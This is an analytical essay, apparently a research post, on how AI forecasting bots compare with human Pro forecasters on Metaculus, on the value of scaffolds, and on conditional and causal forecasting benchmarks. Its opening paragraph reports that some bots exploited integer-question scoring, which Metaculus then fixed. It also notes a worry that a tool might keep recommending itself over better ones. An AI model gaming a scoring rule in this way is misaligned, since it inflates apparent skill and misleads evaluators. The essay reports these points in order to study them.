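The bots' lead on numeric questions is less certain because it comes from only about two dozen questions. Some bots also exploited the scoring. When the answer had to be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, they put all their probability on whole numbers and none in between. People can't easily do this because they draw their forecasts on a screen. When Metaculus found the problem, it changed the format of these questions to remove the advantage.

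A head-to-head score can also fail to show progress when both sides improve. Wilson and Bash, who analysed the Q1 2025 tournament for Metaculus, suggest that the Pros may have improved through practice as a team and better AI tools. They also found weak evidence that the bots were improving on yes-or-no questions. One bot that kept using GPT-4o fell from fourth place in Q3 2024 to 44th out of 45 in Q1 2025, although the model's increasingly outdated knowledge may explain part of that fall.

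### Individual rankings and larger teams

Metaculus also ranks the Pros and bots individually on the shared questions. In the spring, Pros took nine of the top ten places. The best bot, GreeneiBot2, came tenth, and one of Preseen's bots came eleventh, just ahead of the last Pro. In the summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. In Q1 2025, all ten Pros had finished above every bot.

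The order of the forecasters is less certain than these rankings suggest. In the spring, the leading Pro averaged 25.3 points (interval 18.9 to 31.7) and GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.5 (interval 14.4 to 26.5), so the two intervals overlap. Metaculus ranks entrants by total score, so those who miss questions usually place lower. Another of Preseen's bots averaged 23.2 points, which would have put it fifth, but it finished fifteenth because it answered only 71 questions.

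No company clearly leads the bot-only rankings either. The top ten bots in the spring averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points, with a typical uncertainty interval about 8.5 points wide. Preseen came second, Mantic fourth and Cassi sixth, but the differences between them could be due to luck.

The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The bots may have gained more from combining their forecasts than the Pros did. The Pros could see each other's answers, so their individual forecasts probably already had some of the benefit of pooling, and taking the median added less.

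Adding weaker bots lowers a team's score, as it did in the spring. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about as far behind the Pros as the selected bot team had been in Q3 2024. The median gives every member the same weight, so the ten best bots have little influence on a team of 274. Many of the others are also too similar for their errors to cancel out. In the spring, more than sixty entries were Metaculus's own template bots. The choice of team therefore makes a difference of almost 12 points, and a user who picked a bot at random should expect much worse forecasts than the top ten produce together.

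### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest for people and bots, with new questions each week and $5,000 in prizes a season (Metaculus, 2026). Entrants can revise their forecasts while a question is open, and their scores reflect the whole period. They can also see the crowd's forecast once Metaculus reveals it, so a bot in the Cup, unlike one facing the Pros in FutureEval, can learn from the people it is competing against.

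| Season | Results for AI systems |
|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Mantic eighth |
| Fall 2025 | Mantic fourth |
| Spring 2026 | Preseen third, behind two humans |
| Summer 2026, standings on 20 August | The bot laertes first, Cassi fourth, Mantic fifth |

Bots held five of the top ten places in the summer 2026 standings reported by de Neufville, who works with Preseen. The Cup was still running at the time, so the final order may have differed.

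The bots may owe some of this success to doing more research than a person has time for. For one question, Preseen's system read election results that Ethiopia's election board had published in Amharic. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville estimates that an AI model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. He now thinks AI forecasters are close to the best humans, but he compares the Cup results to exhibition matches.

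According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a Cup has only about fifty questions, so a single question can greatly affect the rankings. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 60% chance throughout and everyone else gave it 20%, that forecaster gains about 110 points. On 20 August, only 128 points separated first place from fifth.

Metaculus entered two of its template bots in the early 2025 contest, then called the Quarterly Cup, where one question was how high the better of them would rank. That bot, which used OpenAI's o1 model, predicted its own rank much better than the human crowd did. It was 34th when Metaculus settled the question, and the points raised it to 25th out of 617.

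Luck can also change a forecaster's total by more than the gaps between the leaders. In the spring FutureEval tournament, a typical Pro's peer score had a standard deviation of about 35 points across questions. At that rate, a fifty-question total would have a standard deviation of about 250 points. Cup scores probably vary less because they average each forecast over time, but even half that standard deviation would be about the gap between first and fifth place. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also observes that few of the top ten from spring 2026 were in the top ten early in the summer season, as one would expect if luck strongly affected the rankings.

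Percentile ranks look more impressive than they are when many entrants answer only some of the questions. Mantic's fourth place in fall 2025 put it ahead of 99% of the 539 entrants, but only 42 of them had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. One of Metaculus's template bots came 23rd that season, placing it in the top 5% of all entrants but slightly below the middle of those 42. In spring 2026, another template bot came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, and also 33rd among the 54 who had answered most of the questions.

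Good results in successive seasons are better evidence of skill than a good result in one. In summer 2025, 51 regular entrants forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. If all regular entrants were equally skilled, each would have about an 8 in 51 chance of finishing in the top eight that season and a 4 in 42 chance of finishing in the top four the next. The chance of doing both, as Mantic did, would be about 1.5%. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because people singled out Mantic after seeing its results, and with dozens of regular entrants, one of them might well have done this by luck.

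The best bots therefore probably belong among the serious human entrants, but the Cup results can't show which of those entrants is most accurate. Comparing whole teams on shared questions avoids singling out one lucky entrant. In early 2025, Metaculus copied 27 Cup questions into its bot tournament and compared the bot team with the Cup entrants' combined forecast, taken before the bots could see it. The combined forecast won by 4.8 points per question, but the sample was very small, and both the models and the bots have improved since.

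## Whether specialised work adds anything beyond better general models

By summer 2026, a team of specialised bots performed so similarly to the Pro Forecasters that Metaculus could not determine which was better. The models inside those bots had improved a great deal over the previous two years, so we can't tell from this result how much the specialised work contributed.

Suppose a specialised system reaches a certain accuracy in July, and a base model with a one-paragraph prompt reaches it the following January. The specialised work has brought that accuracy forward by six months. If a charity funded the system, but investors would otherwise have funded it and had it ready by September, the charity's grant brought that accuracy forward by only two months. So a specialised system can be clearly better than a base model even though the grant behind it made little difference.

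### Scaffolds tested against the same model

Metaculus's template bots share a prompt and run a single search, so their results show how well a model forecasts with little help. For a year, the best of them placed near the top of every tournament.

| Season | Best template bot | Bots in the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 4th | 55 |
| Q4 2024 | 6th | 44 |
| Q1 2025 | 1st | 45 |
| Q2 2025 | 2nd | 96 |
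| Fall 2025 | 14th | 134 |
| Spring 2026 | 18th | 173 |

After the Q2 2025 tournament, Metaculus concluded that the underlying model mattered most and that prompts and infrastructure added only "marginal gains". The template bot that kept using GPT-4o had fallen to 82nd of 96 by then as other bots moved to better models, which is consistent with that conclusion.

The early placings understate how much scaffolds add. Metaculus paid for expensive models that many entrants did without, so elaborate bots with cheap models often competed against simple bots with expensive ones. Most entrants in Q2 2025 avoided OpenAI's o3, the best model for forecasting at the time, because of its price. Wilson and Bash report the same about o1 a quarter earlier.

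Comparing bots that use the same model is fairer. In Q2 2025, few bots beat the template bot that shared their model. The winner, Panshul42, used o3 along with other models and scored 5,899 points in total, against 5,131 for the template bot with o3. The gap is about 2 points per question, which could be luck. TomL2bot, whose maker had written the original template prompts while working at Metaculus, had a larger lead. It averaged 9.5 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 4.6 for the template bot with the same model, though their uncertainty intervals overlapped.

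By fall 2025, 34 of the 39 bot makers in Metaculus's survey were using a leading model, and scaffolds began to matter. The top five bots with scaffolds beat the template bot running the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. Eight points is about the difference between forecasting 60% and 65% for an event that happens. The survey's announcement, *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026), concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone uses frontier models.

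The true gain is probably smaller than 5 to 11 points, because these were the five best results out of many. If twenty bots were equally good and each score had a standard error of about 2.1 points, as was typical of the spring 2026 leaders, the top five would still average about 2.6 points above their true score by luck.

The spring 2026 results are weaker evidence that scaffolds help than the fall comparison, because they mix the benefit of a scaffold with that of a newer model. Seventeen of the 111 outside bots finished above the best template bot, compared with one of 54 in Q2 2025. But the template bots kept the same models all season, and the best of them ran on GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-scoring bot makers in the survey used the newer GPT-5.4.

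Anyone who pays for more computing can get part of the gain. The table shows Metaculus scores for template bots competing only against each other in the spring.

| Model | Standard reasoning | Higher reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.6 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.2 | 8.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.5 | 8.6 | 2.2 |

A user gets this improvement by changing one setting. To show the value of its scaffold, a company should therefore compare it with the same model at its highest setting, ideally giving both the same computing budget.

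The time makers spent on their bots is weak evidence about whether scaffolds help. Its correlation with score was 0.20 in Q2 2025, 0.08 in fall 2025 and 0.32 in spring 2026. With only 19 to 41 makers each time, all three figures are compatible with the same modest correlation. Even a correlation of zero wouldn't show that scaffolds are useless, because a good one might not take long to build. Panshul42's maker reported 41 to 80 hours of work, and the maker of the next-best outside bot reported 16 to 40.

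### How many months the lead lasts

Metaculus converted the fall result into time. Base models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so a lead of 5 to 11 points is worth

5/0.9 ≈ 6 months to 11/0.9 ≈ 12 months

and Metaculus summarised this as about nine months. Subtracting the 2.6 points that luck might explain would leave roughly three to nine. The conversion is crude in any case, since it combines a lead in one tournament with a trend across many models and assumes that a point means the same in both.

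Newer figures are less precise. In July 2026 *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put standard models 9 to 12 months behind the best specialised systems. In November Alexander estimated the lag at about six months on the same blog, and expected general models to match top human forecasters by the end of the year. The lag may have halved, but both figures are informal estimates. Repeating the fall comparison with late 2026 models would give much more convincing evidence.

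If a scaffold adds about the same amount to every new model, a company that keeps updating its system will keep its six-month lead indefinitely, even though general models will soon match each level of accuracy it reaches. But if AI companies build the scaffold's functions into their own products, the lead will shrink to nothing.

Mathematics offers a small example of the first pattern. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with ProofCouncil, a scaffold built around it. In October the scaffold solved nine of ten problems and the model alone solved seven. In the previous round, which used different problems and an earlier model, the scaffold solved seven and the model alone solved five. The scaffold's lead stayed at two problems, but the newer model alone matched the scaffold's earlier score, for $36 instead of $3,200. Ten problems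 is a very small sample, and the lead could easily have been one or three.

In forecasting, access to information is probably the part of a scaffold most likely to stay useful when a new model arrives. Better models need less help with reasoning, but they still need a way to find relevant documents. The spring survey supports this weakly. Metaculus found that bots tended to do better if their makers had concentrated on research rather than reasoning (a correlation of 0.26) and if the bots collected text directly from web pages (0.33). Neither result was significant after correction for the number of features tested.

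Startups with unusual data, such as Preseen, may therefore keep an advantage for longer than those with clever prompts. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that no startup's advantage is likely to last long and predicts that the large AI companies will copy what works. Training a specialised model doesn't obviously offer more protection. Mantic trained an open model until it was slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro, but Mantic now also builds on GPT-6.

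### Trend lines against irreducible error

The lead of specialised systems also depends on whether accuracy can keep rising. If accuracy has a limit close to the level of the best human forecasters, specialised systems will reach it first, general models will reach it a few months later, and after that neither will have much of a lead.

Extrapolating from past trends has so far predicted AI's progress in forecasting well. In 2025 the forecaster Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one to two. In October of that year, Bastani and colleagues used ForecastBench to test these predictions. The best models were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year, and extending that trend gave parity with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The Forecasting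 Research Institute announced likely parity in July 2026, four months before the central date. The trend was based on general models with simple prompts, whereas the systems at parity, from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind, were on a leaderboard that allows scaffolds. If scaffolds put those systems a few months ahead of the trend, that would explain why parity arrived early.

Metaculus's trend line gives a later date. Its best template bot was about 16 points behind the Pros, and closing that gap at 0.9 points a month would take about 18 months, until about June 2027. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* added nine months for scaffolding and estimated that the best systems were at about 31 points in July 2026, compared with 36 for the Pros. That would leave the systems about six months behind. There was then almost no gap between the two teams in the summer tournament, although a team of ten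 bots should do better than the single system in that estimate.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who doubt that superintelligence is near, predict that the improvement will stop mattering. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes their view that AI can "blow past human performance" in only a few real-world tasks, as it did in chess. Elsewhere, they argue, much of the error is irreducible because events involve chance, and trained people are already close to the limit. They name forecasting as an example, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at predicting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple automated tools.

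Their argument follows from the formula for the expected Brier score, p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is the event's true probability and q is the forecast. Skill reduces only the second term. Superforecasters scored 0.096 on ForecastBench in 2024. A perfect AI forecaster would barely improve on that score if 0.09 of it was unavoidable, but could nearly halve it if only 0.05 was.

We can't work out the split from the score, even when the forecaster is well calibrated. Ana knows only that 30% of events happen, so she says 30% every time. Her Brier score of 0.21 is exactly what she would expect if every event were a biased coin toss, so she might conclude that she has reached the limit. But Ben, who can tell some of the events apart, scores 0.17. Much of what looks like chance to one forecaster is something another can predict with more information. An AI system that reads election results in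 Amharic or follows diplomatic flights lowers the limit as well as getting closer to it.

If two forecasters are equally accurate overall and their forecasts typically differ by d, averaging the forecasts improves on both of their scores by about (d/2)², so at least that much of their error was avoidable. In spring 2026, the probabilities that the Pros and the bots gave to the actual outcomes typically differed by about a fifth, as with forecasts of 55% and 66%. Averaging those two forecasts improves the score by only 0.003. This small gain doesn't show that the forecasts are near the limit of achievable accuracy, because both teams may have been missing the same information.

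Comparisons with market prices give mixed evidence. Dominus found that none of the ForecastBench entries clearly beat the market, as we would expect if prices were already nearly as accurate as forecasts can be. But most of those entries were weak, and many of the better ones relied on the market price. Bridgewater's researchers improved on market prices by averaging them with their own system's forecasts, so unless leaked answers explain the gain, those prices had missed some useful information.

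Astral Codex Ten answers the objection that world events are chaotic by comparing them to the weather. Nobody can forecast the weather six months ahead, but six-day forecasts are much better than they were in 1990. Forecasts of world events presumably have a limit too, which could be just above the level of the best humans or very far above it.

In 2025, de Neufville doubted that language models were the right tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at producing insights near the edge of human knowledge. He dropped that doubt after they began solving important open problems in mathematics. Those results are a good reason to expect better reasoning, but elections, unlike proofs, involve chance. Better reasoning alone cannot reduce p(1 − p), though it may help a system find evidence that does.

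*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* expects evidence on this question to start appearing by mid-2027 and to be decisive by mid-2028. If the bots keep gaining 0.9 points a month on the Pros, a team that was level with the Pros in summer 2026 will be about 11 points ahead by summer 2027. The standard error of a season's result has recently been about 2 to 3 points, so one season would be enough to distinguish an 11-point lead from zero.

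The seasons so far can't show whether scores are still improving steadily. At the trend rate, scores would have risen about 3.6 points between spring and summer 2026, but the scores Wilson reports imply a gain of 1.0. The standard error of that change is about 3.7, so the result is compatible with either steady progress or no progress.

A fair test of Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction would also have to match its wording. The prediction covers geopolitical events, so a large AI lead on questions about Tesla deliveries or share prices would not refute it. The human team would have to forecast at the same time as the machines, which would address Good Judgment's complaint about comparing new systems with people's forecasts from 2024. The testers would also have to define in advance what counts as a simple automated tool. Metaculus lets its Pros use AI, so if they stay level with the bots in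 2028, that may be because they rely on the same models.

### Forethought's argument about automated research

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that specialised tools will become cheap to develop. Two years ago the main obstacle was model quality, but now it is development work, since current models could support several useful tools that nobody has built. As AI takes over more research and engineering, someone with a large computing budget will be able to have AI systems design and write a tool, run the experiments and improve it.

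Computing power, ways to check quality, and trust then become the scarce resources. Scarce computing power favours rich organisations. Quality checks matter because automated research can improve a tool only if there is a way to determine which version is better. People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that others have adopted, so a mediocre tool that arrives early could be hard to displace. Forethought calls this "trust lock-in" and worries that such a tool might keep recommending itself over better ones.

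Forecasting escapes some of these problems. Developers can use outcomes to tell which version of a forecaster is better, investors are already interested, and a good public record should help to win users. But for forecasts about the distant future, the outcomes will come too late to guide development. An automated process could produce a tool that sounds excellent on those questions but is subtly wrong, and nobody could check it against results for decades.

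There is little evidence that research is already this automated. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives a preliminary answer of no, based on a test by the research group Epoch AI. Metaculus's spring survey, which is more relevant to forecasting bots, asked bot makers whether they had given an AI model a way to score its own attempts and let it experiment on part of their system. Those who had done so scored no better than the others (a correlation of 0.04).

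Neither result seriously weakens Forethought's argument. Forethought says its main points hold even if AI only makes human researchers much faster. Building a scaffold is also far easier than automating AI research. If a hobbyist can build one in two weeks now, AI doesn't have to improve much more before it takes only an afternoon and some money for computing.

### What charitable money changes

Charitable funding probably contributed little to today's most accurate forecasting bots. Investors have backed Mantic and Preseen, and seven of the top ten bot makers in spring 2026 were hobbyists. If charities didn't fund another scaffold, someone would very likely build it anyway within months, or a general model would match its accuracy. This is a reason to doubt the value of grants to improve accuracy on ordinary questions, regardless of why Coefficient Giving closed its forecasting fund.

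Charitable money probably mattered more for the tournaments and benchmarks. Open Philanthropy gave millions to Metaculus and to the Forecasting Research Institute, and the startups now use their public results to attract customers. Hobbyists also need somewhere to enter their bots. Companies might have set up a shared test without charitable funding, but each would have wanted rules that suited its own system.

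This kind of evaluation remains useful when better models arrive, because each new model must be tested again with new forecasting questions, new human forecasts and new comparisons with and without a scaffold. Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money should concentrate on testing other people's tools in public, which may be cheaper than building their own and would push better-funded developers to improve.

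It also recommends training language models only on data from before a strict historical date. Researchers could then test forecasting methods on years of past events after that date. General progress makes this harder with ordinary models, because each new one's training data covers more of the past. Some data also takes human time to collect, such as records of how researchers discuss a difficult judgment, and faster AI will not speed that up much.

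Better general models would solve only part of the problem of public access. Once a chatbot can forecast as well as today's specialised systems, many people will get good forecasts with a subscription they already have. But other people can't see those private answers, so they can't compare systems or check the forecasts later. Bright Line Watch, whose political scientists monitor American democracy, offers a public example in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). It publishes forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch with the systems' reasoning, next to forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community. Readers can also see how questions turned out. A charity could pay for many more such pages at a few dollars per forecast.

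The case for further specialised work is strongest for questions that the tournaments rarely include. Alexander lists forecasts of what would happen under some condition, of what an action would cause, and of AI progress. Adding such forecasts is easy. FutureSearch introduced explicitly causal forecasts after seeing a draft of *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which had pointed out the need for them. Testing their accuracy is much harder, because nobody observes what would have happened if the user had acted differently.

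## Conditional, causal and strategic questions

A finance minister considering a tax cut wants to know how it would affect unemployment. A forecast of next year's unemployment doesn't answer this, because it averages over both decisions the minister might make, weighted by how likely each is. The minister could ask for a conditional forecast, which is the probability of one event given that another happens, but needs a causal forecast, which estimates how much the cut would change the probability of high unemployment.

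The public benchmarks mostly test plain forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity with superforecasters, the evidence came from ForecastBench's dataset and market questions. In the benchmark's original design, Karger and colleagues also gave AI models joint questions. These made up half of the 1,000 questions and asked for the probability of two events together, such as US shares reaching a record high and the country entering a recession. A forecaster who can answer these can also answer conditional questions, because the probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A. But Karger and colleagues didn't ask superforecasters the joint questions, because their time is expensive, so the results can't show how the models compare with people on them.

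Skill on plain questions may not carry over to conditional ones. Many of the best AI entries on ForecastBench start from a market price, and few markets price conditional questions. One reason, according to Alexander, is that a market has to refund every bet if the condition doesn't come true.

Alexander also reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand what they were being asked. Alexander gives no figures, and the test predates the systems that reached parity, so the result is weak evidence of how large the gap is now. In November 2026, the researchers Alexander spoke to thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. They expected gradual improvement and were preparing a benchmark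 to measure it.

### A conditional forecast that misleads

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who has to make a decision. Suppose a country is about to hold an election, and there is a 40% chance that its economy is weak. Voters blame the government for a weak economy, so the opposition wins with a probability of 80% if the economy is weak and 40% if it is strong. The chance of a bad year after the election is 60% if the economy is weak and 20% if it is strong, whoever wins. In 1,000 such elections, we would expect:

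| Economy | Winner | Elections | Followed by a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Opposition | 320 | 192 |
| Weak | Government | 80 | 48 |
| Strong | Opposition | 240 | 48 |
| Strong | Government | 360 | 72 |

The opposition wins 560 times, and a bad year follows 240 of those wins, or 43%. The government wins 440 times, and a bad year follows 120 of those, or 27%. Both conditional forecasts are exactly right, but the winner has no effect on the risk of a bad year. The weak economy causes both the opposition's victory and the bad year. A voter who reads the forecasts might wrongly conclude that electing the opposition adds 16 percentage points to the risk.

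Holding the economy fixed removes the gap. When the economy is weak, a bad year follows 60% of the time under either winner, and when it is strong, 20% of the time. To get one causal forecast for each winner, we average these rates using how common each kind of economy is before the election:

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36

The answer is 36% whichever side wins. The misleading figures used different weights for each winner, since the economy is weak in 57% of the opposition's wins but only 18% of the government's.

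This works only if the forecaster knows about the common cause and can measure it. Suppose the forecaster can't observe the economy directly and relies on a survey that is right 80% of the time. With the survey result held fixed, a bad year still looks 11 points more likely under the opposition (40% against 29%). If the forecaster ignores the economy and holds fixed only things unrelated to it, the whole 16-point gap remains. Data from a million elections wouldn't help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading gap.

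A common cause can also hide a real effect. Suppose the opposition's policies cut the risk of a bad year by 15 percentage points in either kind of economy. The forecast risk would then be 28% if the opposition wins and 27% if the government wins. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to the company's forecasting tool, tells users that nearly identical results mean the condition "does not actually bear on the outcome". A user who followed that guidance here would miss the 15-point reduction.

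Alexander suggests that AI systems could get closer to causal forecasts by holding many factors fixed at once. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to forecast but manageable for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works. The system would have to estimate most combinations without past cases to guide it. The extra factors also help only if they include the important common causes, and some can make the estimate worse. If the winner affects the economy by changing taxes, for example, holding future tax rates fixed would remove part of the effect the voter wants to know about.

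### Asking for the effect of a decision

In one example from *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI-caused event doing more than $1 billion in damage, with and without a US law pausing the training of the most advanced AI systems before the end of 2026. The forecast was 62% with the law and 8% without it. According to the model's written reasoning, Congress was very unlikely (1.5%) to pass such a law unless some shock forced it to, and that shock would probably involve damage from AI. This is sensible as a conditional forecast, but a policymaker could easily take it to mean that a pause causes disasters.

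FutureSearch's remedy is to change the question. Its tool tells the forecaster to imagine advising someone who is about to choose, and to forecast the outcome under each option. Other people may react to the choice. A large donation, for example, might attract further donors. The company says this gives causal forecasts when four conditions hold:

- a particular person is making the decision
- that person supplies the relevant context
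- the decision will come soon
- the decision is hard to reverse

As the election example shows, a choice can mislead a forecaster when it is evidence of something other than its own effects. The second and third conditions make this less likely. If a charity funds the projects it expects to succeed, its decision to fund a project is evidence that the project will succeed, even if the money achieves nothing. A forecaster who already has all the charity's information learns nothing more from its choice. A short delay also leaves less time for a shock that could affect both the choice and the outcome.

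The pause law fails at least the first condition, because hundreds of legislators would decide. FutureSearch acknowledges that it hasn't solved that example, and it recommends the tool for grants, where one funder has the application and can't easily take the money back.

The forecaster's record doesn't show whether the new instructions produce accurate estimates of effects, though FutureSearch cites it as evidence that the tool is reliable. The company judged their accuracy from the system's written reasoning, which it says "appears to work as well as a great human forecaster providing advice". A proper test would compare the forecasts with measured effects.

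### Forecasting the results of real experiments

Randomised experiments measure causal effects. When researchers assign a treatment by lottery, the groups differ beforehand only by chance, so no common cause can systematically link the treatment to the outcome. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) used experiments to score causal forecasts directly.

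Many economists publish a plan before they run an experiment. Vivalt gave these plans to AI models without web access and asked them to predict the size of each effect. One question was how much a set of pricing treatments would change the chance that a shop visitor bought something. To limit leakage, Vivalt used papers whose results first became public after each model's knowledge cutoff. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, most of them randomised experiments.

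Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much an outcome normally varies between people. On 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, that would be an error of about 5 points. But most of the true effects were small too, so a better measure is how far the model improved on simple guesses:

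| Forecast | Mean squared error | After removing sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| No effect | 0.040 | 0.038 |

The last column covers the 538 questions for which Vivalt could estimate how much of the error came from the experiments' imprecision. On those questions, the model's error was less than half that of guessing the average effect. Five of the six models Vivalt tested also estimated their uncertainty roughly correctly, as their 80% ranges contained between 75% and 83% of results.

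This is the best evidence that AI systems can make useful causal forecasts, and it is encouraging because the experiments affected real people. But the questions are a selected group. AI models wrote 14,103 questions from the plans, and about nine-tenths were dropped, mostly because the papers didn't report a matching result. Vivalt notes that well-documented studies may also be the easiest to forecast. The models were compared with simple rules, so the results don't show whether they beat experienced economists. And a government can't randomly assign a war or a national pause on AI training to learn its effect, so success on experiments may not extend to the decisions with the largest consequences.

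### Replaying a saved game

Researchers can observe the missing outcomes in a simulated world. In 2017 IARPA, which had sponsored the earlier forecasting tournaments, proposed having forecasters read reports of computer-played games of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers could then rerun the game under different circumstances to see what would have happened. The Forecasting Research Institute has built a version of this for AI models using Freeciv, a free game modelled on *Civilization*.

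In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), the computer plays a game to turn 60 and saves it. A model reads a report on the rival civilisations and forecasts, for instance, whether one of them will have more than 25 cities by turn 240. The researchers then copy the saved game, change one thing, and let the computer continue playing from the copy. Because the two versions were otherwise identical at the moment of the change, no common cause can explain a systematic difference between them.

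In a pilot, Lee and colleagues either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. Telling the models about the change moved all nine models' forecasts closer to the outcome, but the gains were small. In a separate check with Claude Opus 4.5, mentioning the new government raised the Brier score from 0.169 to 0.360 (lower is better). An empty condition, which changed nothing in the game, scored 0.165, almost the same as no condition, so the model was responding to the change and not to the word "if". Each version of the game was played only once, so luck affected the results. The researchers call the pilot a demonstration.

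*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, November 2026), a larger study with the same short title, reduced the role of luck by continuing each of eight saved games 1,000 times. If a civilisation wins a war in 300 of a game's continuations, the correct forecast is 30%, and the researchers can score a model's forecast by its squared distance from 30%.

They used this to test conditional forecasts. A model first answered a question, then was told one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as that a civilisation had lost three cities, and answered again. The correct answer was then the outcome's frequency among the continuations in which the fact was true. When the fact mattered, the 24 models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved them by the wrong amount, so on average the new information didn't improve their forecasts.

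| Forecast after the new fact | Average squared distance from the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Average of the 24 models | 0.119 |
| How often similar events happened in the other games | 0.064 |
| Correct forecast from before the fact, left unchanged | 0.015 |

The last row shows that most of the models' error came from forecasting Freeciv poorly and had little to do with conditional reasoning. Someone who started with the right probabilities and ignored the news would have done far better than the models did. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because they ran at their lowest reasoning settings and hadn't seen the other games that the simple rule drew on.

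These conditional questions aren't causal, since a civilisation that loses three cities was probably weak already. The November study tested causal questions with a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people. On day 21, between 25% and 90% of them received a vaccine that cut the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%, and models forecast how many more people would catch the disease. All 23 models with complete answers did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine, but the prompt stated how well the vaccine worked, which made that baseline easy to beat. Without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat the standard epidemic equations, so a decision-maker may be better off using a good formula where one exists.

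The study gives some direct evidence on whether ordinary forecasting skill carries over to the vaccine questions. Across 17 models, accuracy on those questions correlated at 0.45 with ForecastBench scores, but the 95% interval runs from −0.14 to 0.88, so the result is compatible with either a strong relationship or none.

Skill may not even carry over from one type of question to another about the same game. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models gave better yes-or-no forecasts in Freeciv but worse ranges for quantities 210 turns ahead. The stronger models extended growth trends further, so their upper estimates were much too high when a civilisation collapsed. The pattern also appeared in historical data on measles and house prices. But it may be fragile, since stronger models gave better ranges at every distance in the November study,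 which looked no more than 150 turns ahead.

### Checking forecasts that will never have an outcome

Nobody will ever observe the result of a policy that a government rejected. Researchers can still check whether a system's forecasts contradict each other. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%, and a conditional forecast must fit with the plain ones:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

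Claude Opus 5's forecasts about the pause law imply an overall chance of disaster of 0.015 × 62% + 0.985 × 8%, or about 8.8%. If the model gave 20% when asked about a disaster on its own, we would know without waiting for an outcome that at least one of its forecasts was wrong.

Betting gives a way to measure how bad a contradiction is. Suppose a forecaster gives A a 50% chance, B a 60% chance if A happens, and both together a 40% chance. The last figure should be 30%. Someone could make three bets with this forecaster at those odds:

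1. Sell a bet that pays $1 if both happen, for 40 cents.
2. Buy a bet that pays $1 if B happens, for 60 cents, with a refund if A doesn't happen.
3. Buy a bet that pays 60 cents if A happens, for 30 cents.

The bettor makes 10 cents whatever happens, which is exactly the gap between 40% and 30%.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) reports that more consistent AI forecasters also tended to have better Brier scores on questions with known outcomes. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including ones on conditional probabilities, while other checks were poor indicators of accuracy. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign when no outcome is available. But the correlation compares whole forecasters, and better models may simply be better at both things, so making a particular system more consistent may not make it more accurate. Passing a consistency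 check is also weaker evidence of skill when the developer has built the system to be consistent. FutureSearch's tool, for instance, forecasts an outcome with and without a condition in a single step to keep the two answers coherent.

Ordinary consistency checks also can't detect the mistake in the election example. The opposition wins 56% of the time, and 0.56 × 43% + 0.44 × 27% gives 36%, the correct overall chance of a bad year. The forecasts are consistent even though the voter draws the wrong conclusion from them. A better check for causal forecasts is to ask about an action that can't affect the outcome, as Lee and colleagues did with their empty condition. A system that predicts a large effect from such an action is probably treating it as evidence about something else.

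### Options and opponents

A forecaster predicts whether an event will happen, while a strategist decides whether to take an action. The strategist also has to think of possible actions, anticipate how others will respond and plan several steps ahead. *bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes this difference among the reasons that few organisations use forecasting.

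Consider a navy that faces a 20% risk of a clash if it keeps patrolling a disputed area. If it reroutes the patrol and its rival does nothing, the risk falls to 8%. But there is a 50% chance that the rival sees the move as a retreat and sends in more ships, which would raise the risk to 30%. The overall risk after rerouting is then

0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 30% = 19%

so rerouting achieves almost nothing. A forecaster who assumed that the rival's behaviour would stay the same would have promised a reduction of 12 points.

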